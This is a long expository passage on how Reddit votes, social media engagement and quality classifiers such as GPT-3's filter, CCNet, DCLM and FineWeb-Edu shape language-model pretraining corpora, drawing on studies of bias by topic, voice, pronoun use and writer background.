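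The evidence on personal experience is mixed. In *The Language of Approval*, words about family and feelings slightly raised a post's odds of a high score. Comments on advice questions show a different pattern. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that finds relevant Reddit discussions and uses AI to write one answer from them. They asked it 10,000 questions based on real posts about topics such as money, health, law and relationships, then collected the 14.68 million comments in the discussions it found.

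The researchers compared comments within the same discussion to learn what voters preferred. Formal comments tended to rank higher. Comments with more positive emotion ranked lower, as did those written in what the researchers call an experiential voice, which uses the past tense, references to feelings and words such as "I". Toxic and negative comments ranked higher, but only by 1–2% of the distance from the bottom of a discussion to the top.

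The man who had just run his first five kilometres might therefore do well with a post about it on a running forum. If he told the same story in reply to a beginner asking how to train, he would probably rank below someone who wrote "Run three times a week, slowly enough to talk". The studies' results may also differ because of how they measured personal writing. GPT-4o could label a comment relatable even if it never mentioned its author, as with "Everyone has a drawer like that", while *The Wisdom of the Loudest* counted particular kinds of words. Some subreddits, including r/legaladvice and r/science, also forbid personal anecdotes.

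Reddit Answers then selects again from the comments that voters favoured. The median comment it used ranked above 91% of the comments in its discussion, while the median comment it passed over ranked above 45%. A more experiential voice lowered a comment's odds of selection by 21%, and the comment's votes and position explained a little over a third of this effect. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments it quoted, but only 0.06% of the text in its answers. A second filter can therefore strengthen a preference that voters already had.

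### Qualities that voters reward but cannot easily describe

On r/WritingPrompts, users write stories in response to each other's ideas, and readers vote on the stories. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which of about 96,000 stories received more upvotes. One method used a language model's judgments of how well each story met up to 144 written criteria, such as having rhythm when read aloud. The other trained a language model directly on the stories and their votes.

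Spangher and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a highly upvoted story above one with few votes, so guessing scores 0.5. The written criteria reached 0.67, and adding more stopped helping. The trained model reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after correcting for cues unrelated to quality. They estimate that written criteria account for only 57% of what is predictable about these votes. The criteria did as well as the trained model on experts' lists of the best stories, and they accounted for about 85% of what was predictable about upvotes on r/Jokes.

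When the criteria and the trained model chose different stories for the same prompt, readers' favourite matched the model's choice about one and a half times as often as the criteria's. In another test, on 7,236 AI-written stories, the criteria favoured rising tension, a clear payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the model chose a first-person account with no dialogue. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that readers have knowledge they cannot express, since a language model might be using cues that nobody has identified.

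The written criteria missed some qualities, including voice, which is central to how writers present themselves. A developer who checks a corpus for boasting or politeness could therefore overlook some of the effect of votes on the corpus, while a model that learns from the text itself might still pick it up.

### Outrage and engagement ranking

Studies of Twitter (now X) show that audiences reward anger. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, used software to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When someone's outrage brought more likes and shares than usual, they tended to express more of it the next day. When the feedback doubled, outrage rose by about 2–3%. In two experiments with 240 people in total, the researchers controlled the feedback, and participants again learned to express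 more outrage when it earned approval.

An increase of 2–3% is small, but it could build up over years of posting. Users in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to likes, apparently because they were following the norms around them. The study shows that people repeat outrage when others reward it, but it is weaker evidence that outrage usually earns more approval than calm writing.

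The site's ranking software also affects what people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for users in 2023 with the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely people were to like, share or reply to them. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers said the political tweets it chose made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones.

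Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Clicks and stated preferences are both forms of audience approval, but in this study they selected different tweets.

### Links, comments and likes on X

Votes depend on what voters see, which for a link on Reddit is often only the title. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) recorded everything that 309 Reddit users did on the site for a year, and found that they cast 73% of their votes on posts without first opening the content. A link's score may therefore reflect its title and the publisher's name more than the page itself. Writers gain little from a likeable manner if most voters never open the page, so link votes probably have a fairly weak effect on how the writers in a corpus such as WebText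 present themselves.

Comments are usually short, and people read them before voting. They judge the author's manner directly, next to the remark the comment answers, so quick wit and a firm answer have an advantage over a careful account of both sides. On X, readers see an account's name, picture and history, and many already follow it. A like there can reward the person as much as the post, which gives writers more reason to build a consistent public character.

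Downvotes also affect which posts do well. Suppose one post pleases 60 people and annoys 50, while another pleases 20 and annoys nobody. On Reddit, the first ends with a score of 11 and the second with 21, counting each author's automatic upvote. X has no downvote that lowers the total, so the first gets 60 likes and the second gets 20. Angry replies to the first post may also lead the ranking software to show it to more people. Compared with writing that annoys nobody, divisive writing therefore does better on X than on Reddit. This may partly explain why toxicity lowers a post's chances on Reddit while engagement ranking on Twitter favoured anger, though Reddit's moderators also remove many hostile posts.

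These differences are inferred from how the sites work, and none of the studies above compared the same writers on both sites. If this reasoning is right, the results of training a model on popular posts from X may not apply to a model trained on pages that Reddit users linked to.

### How writers adapt to past approval

Votes can change writing before developers collect it. Goyal and colleagues cite two studies of this in *The Language of Approval*. Gurjar and colleagues found that when a social media user's post suddenly went viral, the user posted more often and wrote posts more like the successful one. Lambert and colleagues found that Reddit users whose posts earned many upvotes or an award later received more approval than they otherwise would have, and moderators removed fewer of their posts. This later approval may mean that these users had become better writers, or only that they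 had learned what their audience liked.

An earlier study, *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014), found no such benefit from praise in comments on four large news sites. Users whose comments got good ratings did not write more or better afterwards. Those with bad ratings wrote more, and their later comments were worse. The sites and methods differ too much to say which result is more general, and approval may matter more where people have a lasting reputation to protect.

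If writers do adapt, approval affects the data twice, first through what they write and then through what a filter keeps. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 posts on a running forum tell a dramatic story of transformation, and that a vote threshold keeps 60% of those and 30% of the others. It keeps 60 dramatic posts and 270 others, so the dramatic share rises from 10% to 18%. Suppose members then notice which posts do well, and a year later 300 of every 1,000 posts are dramatic. The same threshold keeps 180 of them and 210 others, so the dramatic share is 46%, and most of the increase from 10% comes from the change in what members write.

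A developer who removed the vote threshold would still collect a pool in which 30% of the posts were dramatic. Comparing the posts a filter keeps with those it rejects therefore misses part of the effect of approval, because the people who wrote the rejected posts were hoping to please the same voters.

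## Classifiers trained to recognise approved text

Votes, stars and citations exist only for pages that somebody has noticed, and Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl alone holds about 270 times as many pages as WebText. A quality classifier lets a developer score pages that lack these signals.

### How a classifier scores a page

The developer pairs the reference corpus with a similar amount of ordinary crawl text and trains the classifier to tell which collection a page came from. The training data doesn't include reasons why the reference pages are good, and the crawl text, as a random sample of the web, includes some excellent writing.

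Many of these classifiers simply count words. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is typical of the reference corpus and negative if it is typical of the contrast. It adds up the weights of the words on a page to get a total, t, and converts this to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). If "according" has a weight of 0.8, "study" 0.7, "click" −1.5 and "cheap" −1, a page that contains "according" and "study" once each has a total of 1.5 and scores 0.82. A page that contains "click" and "cheap" twice each has a total of −5 and scores 0.007. Shuffling the words on either page would not change its score, even if it made the page's claims false.

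Some classifiers also count bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), so "click here" can have its own weight. Developers accept such crude tools because crawls are so large. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) needed about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores to clean and score one Common Crawl snapshot of roughly three billion pages, using a scoring model that only looks at short runs of words.

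### The GPT-3 filter

OpenAI described its filter in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts. It was trained with text from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books found on the web as positive examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl text as negative examples.

OpenAI published neither the classifier nor its training data, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction from public substitutes. The reconstruction was trained to distinguish good examples, made up of 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the book collection Books3, from 240 million words of a September 2019 crawl. It correctly identified which of the two groups held-out text came from 91.7% of the time, so approved and ordinary text differ enough for simple word statistics to separate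 them. This figure doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises quality, because an excellent crawled page counts as a mistake if it scores high.

OpenAI's filter selects pages at random, giving higher-scoring pages better odds, rather than keeping every page above a cutoff. For each page, it draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large. A parameter called alpha sets how rare the large draws are, and OpenAI set it to 9. The filter keeps the page if the draw is greater than 1 minus the page's score.

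The chance of keeping a page follows from this rule. OpenAI's appendix gives the rule as a line of code that calls a function from NumPy, a software library for numerical work. The classical Pareto distribution starts at 1, and the chance that a draw exceeds some number y is y^−alpha. According to the documentation from NumPy, its function draws from a shifted version that starts at 0, which amounts to subtracting 1 from every classical draw. The chance that a shifted draw exceeds x is therefore (1 + x)^−alpha. Putting in 1 − score for x and 9 for alpha gives:

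chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

The shift matters because with the classical version every draw would be at least 1, and 1 − score is never more than 1, so the filter would keep practically everything.

EleutherAI used the same rule for Pile-CC but set alpha to 3, which makes the filter much more lenient.

| Page's score | Chance of keeping it, alpha 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping it, alpha 3 (Pile-CC) |
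|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Under OpenAI's setting of 9, a page that scores 0.9 is 16 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.5. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages along with a few that were unlike the reference corpus, and it chose the setting to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText. Reddit votes therefore influenced both the classifier's examples of good text and the strictness of the filter.

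The filter cut the crawl text from 45 TB to 570 GB, keeping about 1.3% of it. Pages that scored 0 had a 0.2% chance of being kept, so they would make up only about 15% of the kept text even if nearly the whole crawl had scored 0, assuming they were of average length. OpenAI reported that filtering lowered the model's prediction error on samples of other text, but gave no figures.

EleutherAI's classifier used bigrams in fastText, a program for classifying text quickly. Gao and colleagues tried all of The Pile as good examples before settling on OpenWebText2 alone. With alpha at 3, the filter kept 24% of the pages. At OpenAI's setting of 9 it would have kept 6.0%, nearly five times OpenAI's share. The classifiers were trained on different examples, and EleutherAI had stripped out menus and other clutter more carefully beforehand. A score of 0.9 from one classifier is therefore not equivalent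 to 0.9 from another.

Baack's figure for Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's data counts the tokens that OpenAI collected. The filtered crawl supplied only 60% of the text used in training, because OpenAI repeated the sources it trusted more. An expanded version of WebText supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. The model went through the expanded WebText 2.9 times on average but saw less than half of the filtered crawl. Each token from a page that Reddit users had approved was therefore used, on average, six to seven times as often as a token from a page that only resembled those pages.

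OpenAI also removed pages that were already in WebText from the filtered crawl. What remained was by design a collection of lookalikes.

### Wikipedia as the standard

CCNet, the pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook, scores web pages without contrast text. They trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each page. The model estimates the next token from the four before it, using counts of which tokens tend to follow one another. The score is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average negative base-2 log probability per token. If the model gave every token on a page a 1 in 200 chance, the page's perplexity would be 200. Low perplexity means that a page reads rather like Wikipedia.

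For each of 48 languages, the pipeline sorts pages into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail. Wenzek and colleagues found that news and other well-written text mostly went into the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, as they had hoped, but also good writing whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. They therefore labelled the pages and deleted none of them. Developers who use the labels to discard the tail also lose this good writing.

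Filters of this type score text on its style as well as its content. A reader who explains in a blog comment how she fixed her boiler may be right, but her comment will probably get a low score because it uses conversational phrases that rarely appear in an encyclopedia.

To build the training data for LLaMA, a family of models released in 2023, Meta ran five Common Crawl snapshots through the CCNet pipeline, including its perplexity filter (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). It then trained a classifier to tell pages cited in Wikipedia from pages picked at random, and dropped every page that the classifier did not label as cited. This filtered crawl supplied 67% of the training mix. Another 15% came from C4, an older public corpus filtered mostly by rules about things such as punctuation and page length. Touvron and colleagues don't report what share of pages the classifier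 removed.

*AboutMe* (2024) describes two types of classifier trained against the same contrast text. One learned from Wikipedia's own articles, and the other from up to 300 million tokens of pages that English Wikipedia cites. Wikipedia's editors write the articles in a house style that bans opinion and discourages "I", but they don't write the cited pages. A filter based on citations should therefore accept a wider range of voices, although the pages still have to be of a kind that editors consider trustworthy.

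Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists several classifiers that the company tried, including one for Wikipedia references and one trained on judgements by Llama 2, an earlier Meta model. Other developers were also starting to use language models as judges.

### Reddit explanations, AI answers and educational value

DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a 2024 project for comparing ways of filtering the same huge crawl. Its classifier is a fastText model that uses bigrams. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the classifier's good examples are high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things, and text from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset made for training AI assistants. The classifier learns to distinguish these from text in RefinedWeb, an already cleaned corpus.

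Because the contrast text is clean, the classifier can't succeed just by spotting menus and spam, and probably has to rely on finer differences, such as how directly a text answers a question. If so, it favours a particular manner of writing more than a classifier trained on raw crawl text does. No published test isolates the effect of the contrast text, so this is an inference from how classifiers learn.

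OpenHermes also introduces a new kind of approval, because an assistant's answers reflect the preferences of the people who trained it, including those who ranked its answers. Pages that resemble such answers score higher, so a base model trained on those pages may pick up some of an assistant's manner before its own post-training. Anyone who compares a model before and after post-training to trace its voice has to allow for this.

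FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages without using votes. It draws them from FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl introduced in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as each page met successive criteria in the prompt. Rating the whole corpus this way would have cost far too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to score every page. The usual cutoff for keeping a page is a score of 3.

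The small model has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens at a time (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*). Since 512 tokens fill less than a page and a half of print, a long article's score may depend only on its opening.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also checked the ratings that such a classifier learns from. They had master's students rate 100 pages, three students to a page, using the same criteria as the language model. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, on a scale where a single point often decides whether a page is included. The gap may be smaller on typical pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz deliberately picked pages on which the classifier was easy to mislead. They used Llama 3.1 for this comparison, a slightly later model than the original rater.

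### What newer corpora use, and whose approval it represents

Open corpora from 2025 and 2026 mostly build on DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's approaches. Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's 2025 corpus, has its own educational classifiers. Their names indicate that the language models Mixtral and Nemotron-4 supplied the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list the 2025 models EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among those that relied on classifier filtering. In October 2026, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* still used the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers to judge crawled pages, with two newer ones, JQL-Edu and FineWeb2-HQ, for languages other than English.

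Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) survey several other scoring methods in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*. AskLLM asks a language model whether a page would be useful for training. QuRating has a language model compare pairs of pages on qualities such as writing style and expertise. PreSelect takes a set of existing models and favours pages on which their prediction errors best forecast their scores on later tests, so it depends on test results rather than on anyone's taste.

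In QuRating, selecting pages by writing style gave lower perplexity than selecting by any of its other criteria, but it hardly improved results on downstream tasks compared with choosing pages at random. This is slight evidence that developers who care mainly about test scores have little reason to filter for good style, though filtering for something else may still change a corpus's style.

| Filter | Good examples or rater | Contrast | Whose approval it represents |
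|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet (2019) | Wikipedia articles | None | Wikipedia editors, as writers |
| GPT-3 (2020) | WebText, Wikipedia, books | Raw crawl text | Reddit voters, Wikipedia editors, and whoever chose the books |
| Pile-CC (2021) | OpenWebText2 | Raw crawl text | Reddit voters |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Random pages | Wikipedia editors, as readers |
| DCLM (2024) | r/ExplainLikeImFive posts, synthetic assistant data | Cleaned web text | One subreddit's voters, and the people who trained the AI |
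| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Ratings by Llama 3 | Pages with lower ratings | Developers who wrote the instructions, as a language model applied them |

On this evidence, audience approval in the strict sense has become less important. In 2021 a classifier could reflect only the preferences of Reddit voters. The FineWeb-Edu classifier reflects a developer's idea of educational text, and Reddit influences it only through whatever Llama 3 had learned from the site. DCLM's classifier is the main current exception, and its voters belong to one subreddit with an unusual purpose. If recent models share a style that audiences reward, direct votes are a less likely cause than they would have been for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

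### Length, subject and style

A classifier uses whatever distinguishes its two collections, including features unrelated to quality. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one with OpenOrca, a set of instructions with AI-written answers, as the reference corpus and RedPajama-V2, a very large web corpus, as the contrast. OpenOrca's texts were shorter than the web pages, so the classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts. Changing the lengths of the reference examples didn't remove this bias, which went away only when they chose contrast pages that were similarly short. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile, a set of pages selected for their factual content, showed no such bias.

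A classifier that favours short text may make confident answers more common, even if none of its weights have to do with confidence. A person who tells a story, qualifies it and admits a few doubts usually needs more words than a person who gives a firm answer.

Subject matter can also mislead a classifier. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on OpenWebText2, at settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages. He then measured how much of the remaining text resembled books. This share stayed roughly level until the filter had discarded about 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply, although it should have risen if the classifier had been detecting quality in general. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. Gao also found that models trained on the most heavily filtered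 text were usually not the best, although how much filtering helps depends on the size of the model and the corpus.

Gao explains this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Dropping the worst-scoring pages removes plenty of junk, because almost all junk scores badly. Among the remaining pages, differences in score depend more on how closely a page resembles the pages Reddit users link to, such as news. A stricter cutoff therefore selects increasingly for that resemblance and less for quality.

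Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested style more directly. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5, a large language model, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to change only the presentation, not the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Nvidia's two.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that reached the cutoff of 3 only after rewriting |
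|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while its detailed results give the 6% in the table. Either figure is a considerable change, because the average page scores far below the cutoff and only a minority of pages pass to begin with. At the stricter cutoff of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier after failing in their original form.

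In a second test, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewriting raised the average score in every one. Before rewriting, some subjects scored much higher than others, with science near the top. A cutoff of 3 or 4 will therefore increase the share of science in a corpus, whatever the style of the pages.

Rewriting may really have made the pages more educational. A language model restructuring a messy web page will probably also remove repetition and explain things in a better order, and a student might learn more from the result. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz concede that automatic rewriting introduces errors and noise, and treat their figures as approximate. But the students' lower ratings, on pages where rewriting had most easily raised the classifier's score, suggest that at least part of the gain was undeserved.

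The test changes the voice of a page while largely preserving its content, which comparisons of kept and dropped pages can't do. It supports the prediction that approval makes models sound dry and impersonal more than it supports either rival prediction, that approval makes them look more virtuous or that it makes them louder. If Qwen rewrote the runner's post about his first five kilometres, the result might be a paragraph about a man who completed a race after six months of training, probably without his thanks to the forum or his advice never to give up.

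Nobody has published the equivalent test for other voices. A researcher could rewrite the same pages to sound warmer, more boastful or more modest, and see which versions score higher. DCLM's classifier, which was trained on friendly explanations and assistant answers, might give quite different results from FineWeb-Edu's.

### Removing bad text versus imitating good text

Developers often explain classifier filtering as a way to get more text like the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this idea by training 350-million-parameter models on text filtered with increasing strictness. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions generally rose with stricter filtering. But with most reference corpora, the models got better at predicting the reference corpus only up to a point, then got worse. Some models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted it worse than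 a model trained on unfiltered text.

If a classifier learns its task perfectly from equal amounts of the reference corpus and the crawl, it gives a page a score of r/(r + c), where r is how common that kind of page is in the reference corpus and c is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose news reports make up 300 of every 1,000 pages in the reference corpus and 100 of every 1,000 in the crawl, while plain explanations of science make up 2 and 0.1. News reports score 300/400, or 0.75, and science explanations score 2/2.1, or 0.95. A very strict filter would keep the science explanations and drop the news, although news is 150 times as common in the reference corpus. A model trained on the result would get better at explaining science and worse at predicting most of the reference corpus.

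Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this pattern by dividing one reference corpus into ten parts by the classifier's own scores. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring tenth, which was the least like ordinary web text. They got much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, as if the classifier had filtered the reference corpus too.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to pick the top 20% of the crawl, a reference corpus big enough to train on directly. They then trained a second classifier on that corpus and kept only the top 1% of the pages it scored. A model trained on the reference corpus answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, and a model trained on the second selection answered 53.8%, so the second classifier had selected better training text than the examples it was meant to imitate. They conclude that the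 main benefit of filtering comes from removing bad text.

They also asked whether the scores rank text by quality more generally. They tested whether a model trained on better text predicts worse text more accurately than a model trained on the worse text itself. This mostly held when they created the worse text by scrambling the words in some documents. It did not hold for text sorted by classifier score, where pages with middling scores were often the most useful to train on. They suggest that the scores mostly reflect similarity in style and subject.

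These experiments used small models and mostly measured how well they answered questions, so they provide no direct evidence about how a model talks about itself. But the formula implies that a classifier can make a trait more common only if the trait is more common in approved pages than in the crawl, or tends to occur with something else that is. Reddit users may well reward warmth, but if sales pages and company blogs are equally warm, warmth itself doesn't help the classifier tell the collections apart. Predicting a filter's effect on a model's voice therefore requires knowing the voice of the contrast text as well as that of the approved text.

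## Whose writing the filters keep and remove

Researchers can find out whose writing a classifier scores higher by running it on pages whose writers they know something about. Two large studies have done this, one with school newspapers and the other with personal and business websites. In both, the researchers rebuilt the filters from published descriptions.

### High school newspapers

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* asked whether GPT-3's filter favours writing from some American communities over others. School newspapers suit this question because they are similar in kind, and public records describe the places the schools serve. The researchers collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools that used the same website template. They kept articles from 2010 to 2019 and dropped any school with fewer than 100, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools in every state.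 They scored each article with their reconstruction of the filter's classifier.

The students' articles scored lower than general news, as one would expect of amateurs writing about school life. To compare schools, the researchers averaged each newspaper's scores and ran a regression on the 968 schools they could match with official records. A regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. In the table, one point is 0.01 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1.

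| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more of the county's population is rural | −0.7 points |
| 10 percentage points more local adults have a college degree | +0.6 points |
| Local homes are worth twice as much | +1.0 point |
| The school has twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| The school is public rather than private | +1.5 points |

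Each effect is small, but they tend to occur together. One school might have 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 500 students in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $200,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between their scores. OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 keeps a page with probability (2 − score)^−9, so an article that scores 0.38 is half as likely to get into the corpus as one that scores 0.50.

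All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (an R² of 0.14), so a newspaper's location is a poor guide to how the filter will treat it. Some of the individual effects also depend on which factors the regression includes. When the researchers added the racial make-up of each school, home values no longer had a clear effect. When they added the local Republican vote share in 2016, which was associated with lower scores, neither home values nor rural population had a clear effect. Rural, poorer and Republican areas overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects reliably.

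The school regression didn't control for topic. Students in wealthy suburbs may write more about national politics, which the classifier scores very highly, and this could explain some of the gap.

### The effect of writing "I" and "you"

The most direct evidence about voice comes from a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles from these newspapers. Articles containing a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I", "we" or "you", scored about 5 points lower than others of similar length on similar subjects. Third-person pronouns made no reliable difference.

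If an impersonal article scores 0.50 and a similar first-person one scores 0.45, their chances of passing the GPT-3 filter are 2.6% and 1.9%, so the first-person article is about a quarter less likely to be in the corpus. If half the articles in the original pool were first-person, the filter would reduce their share to about 43%. With EleutherAI's more lenient setting for Pile-CC, the same 0.05 gap would make the first-person article only about 9% less likely to pass, and the share would fall to between 47% and 48%.

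Other features of an article matter more. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food and restaurants, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, which makes an article that would have scored 0.50 about 1.7 times as likely to get through. Nait Saada and colleagues found the opposite preference in a classifier trained on OpenOrca's short answers, so the preference for length probably depends on the reference corpus.

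The pronoun measure is crude because it records only whether a pronoun occurs, so an article that quotes a student saying "I" presumably counts as first-person even if the reporter never appears in it. Such mistakes would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one. But the study covers opinion pieces by teenagers, and its ten subject groups are broad. An article that uses "I" may differ from others in its group in other ways, for instance by describing a family holiday where they discuss the tourist industry.

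### Accuracy, essay grades and literary prizes

The researchers also compared the classifier's scores with fact-checkers' ratings of news outlets. They found no clear difference in scores between 9,900 articles from outlets rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, which is unsurprising because the classifier only counts words. However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet may publish many accurate articles.

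The next sample was 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Examiners' grades correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The essay question affected the scores far more. Among essays with middling grades, those on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged about 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel in a group averaged about 0.04. Under GPT-3's rule, a page that scores 0.74 is about fifty times as likely to get into the corpus as one that scores 0.04.

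The researchers point out that the question about travel tended to draw out personal experiences. This fits the result on pronouns, but most of the gap must have another cause, because essays on several other questions scored nearly as low as those on travel. Essays about advertisements probably contain many words that are common in news and business writing.

Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. Some of the prize-winning books came from Books3, which is part of the classifier's reference corpus. A book can therefore score low even if it comes from the reference corpus, because the classifier learns from what is common there, and a few plays among thousands of novels have little influence on it.

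### Ten million websites and the people behind them

*AboutMe* tested a wider range of writers and filters. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "About me" or "About us" page in Common Crawl's data from 2020 to 2023. They used that page to identify each owner's interests, occupation and country, then ran the filters on another page picked at random from the same site.

Of the ten filters, four were GPT-3-style classifiers with different reference corpora, one measured perplexity under a model of Wikipedia, one applied rules about features like length and repetition, and four identified English text. For the classifiers, the researchers simulated a strict filter that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that drops only the bottom 10%. A classifier with no preference for a subject would keep 10% of that subject's pages in the strict test and drop 10% in the lenient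 one. The table gives the results for two classifiers, one trained on pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted and the other on pages that Wikipedia cites.

| | Most often kept by the strict filter | Most often dropped by the lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit links: subjects | News 32%, books 20%, software 20% | Real estate 20%, homes 18%, furniture and jewellery 17% |
| Wikipedia citations: subjects | News 28%, clubs 23%, music 23% | Blogs 21%, furniture and jewellery 20%, homes 19% |
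| Reddit links: occupations | Game developers 43%, game designers 39%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27%, realtors 26% |
| Wikipedia citations: occupations | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30%, historians 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24%, crafters 24% |

The filters' preferences match the sources. Reddit's users in these years were mostly young men, and many of its busiest forums discuss news. In OpenWebText, the most common sources are the BBC and *The Guardian*, and 1% of the domains supply 75% of the documents, according to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. Wikipedia's editors need sources on public figures and events, so pages by mayors and historians resemble what the editors cite.

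Losing some of the dropped pages matters little. The researchers sampled pages from the shopping subjects that several filters often dropped, and found mostly product names and specifications. Home inspectors and realtors probably score badly because their pages are advertisements. Dropping the quilters' pages is harder to justify, since a page on how to make a quilt may be as instructive as one on how to make a game. A third classifier, trained on Wikipedia articles, dropped about 19% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy" or "mama", nearly twice the neutral rate.

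Pages by people in prestigious occupations tended to score higher. Across occupations with survey ratings of prestige, the correlation between prestige and score was 0.17 to 0.23 for the five quality filters that use a model, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Salary had a clear relationship with only two of the ten filters, the rules and the Wikipedia perplexity score, so the classifiers seem to respond to subjects that carry prestige rather than to income.

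The wording on a page can strengthen these preferences. Pages by people in favoured occupations, such as game developers, scored even higher when they used more of the occupation's typical vocabulary. For occupations that already scored low, such as realtors, typical vocabulary either didn't help or lowered the score.

### Individuals and organisations

*AboutMe* predicted that the filters would favour organisations, which can pay for editors and professional writers, but mostly found the opposite. Individuals own 25% of the sites, but they wrote 37% of the pages that the GPT-3-type classifier kept in the strict test and 34.5% of those kept by the classifier trained on Reddit links. The set of rules dropped 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

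Many organisations in the sample are shops and service companies, whose pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. But subject does not fully explain the difference in scores. Within 43 of the 50 subject groups, the Reddit-link classifier scored individuals' pages clearly higher than organisations' pages. The classifier trained on Wikipedia citations did so in only 16. Under its strict test, individuals' share of pages rose only from 25% to 27.6%.

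This seems to conflict with the lower scores for "I" and "you" in school newspapers, but the newspaper study compared opinion articles with one another, while *AboutMe* compared a person's page with, for example, a plumbing company's. An individual's page can also be impersonal. A historian's website may contain an essay on a medieval trade route that never mentions the historian, and the classifiers would probably score it highly.

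### Countries and regions

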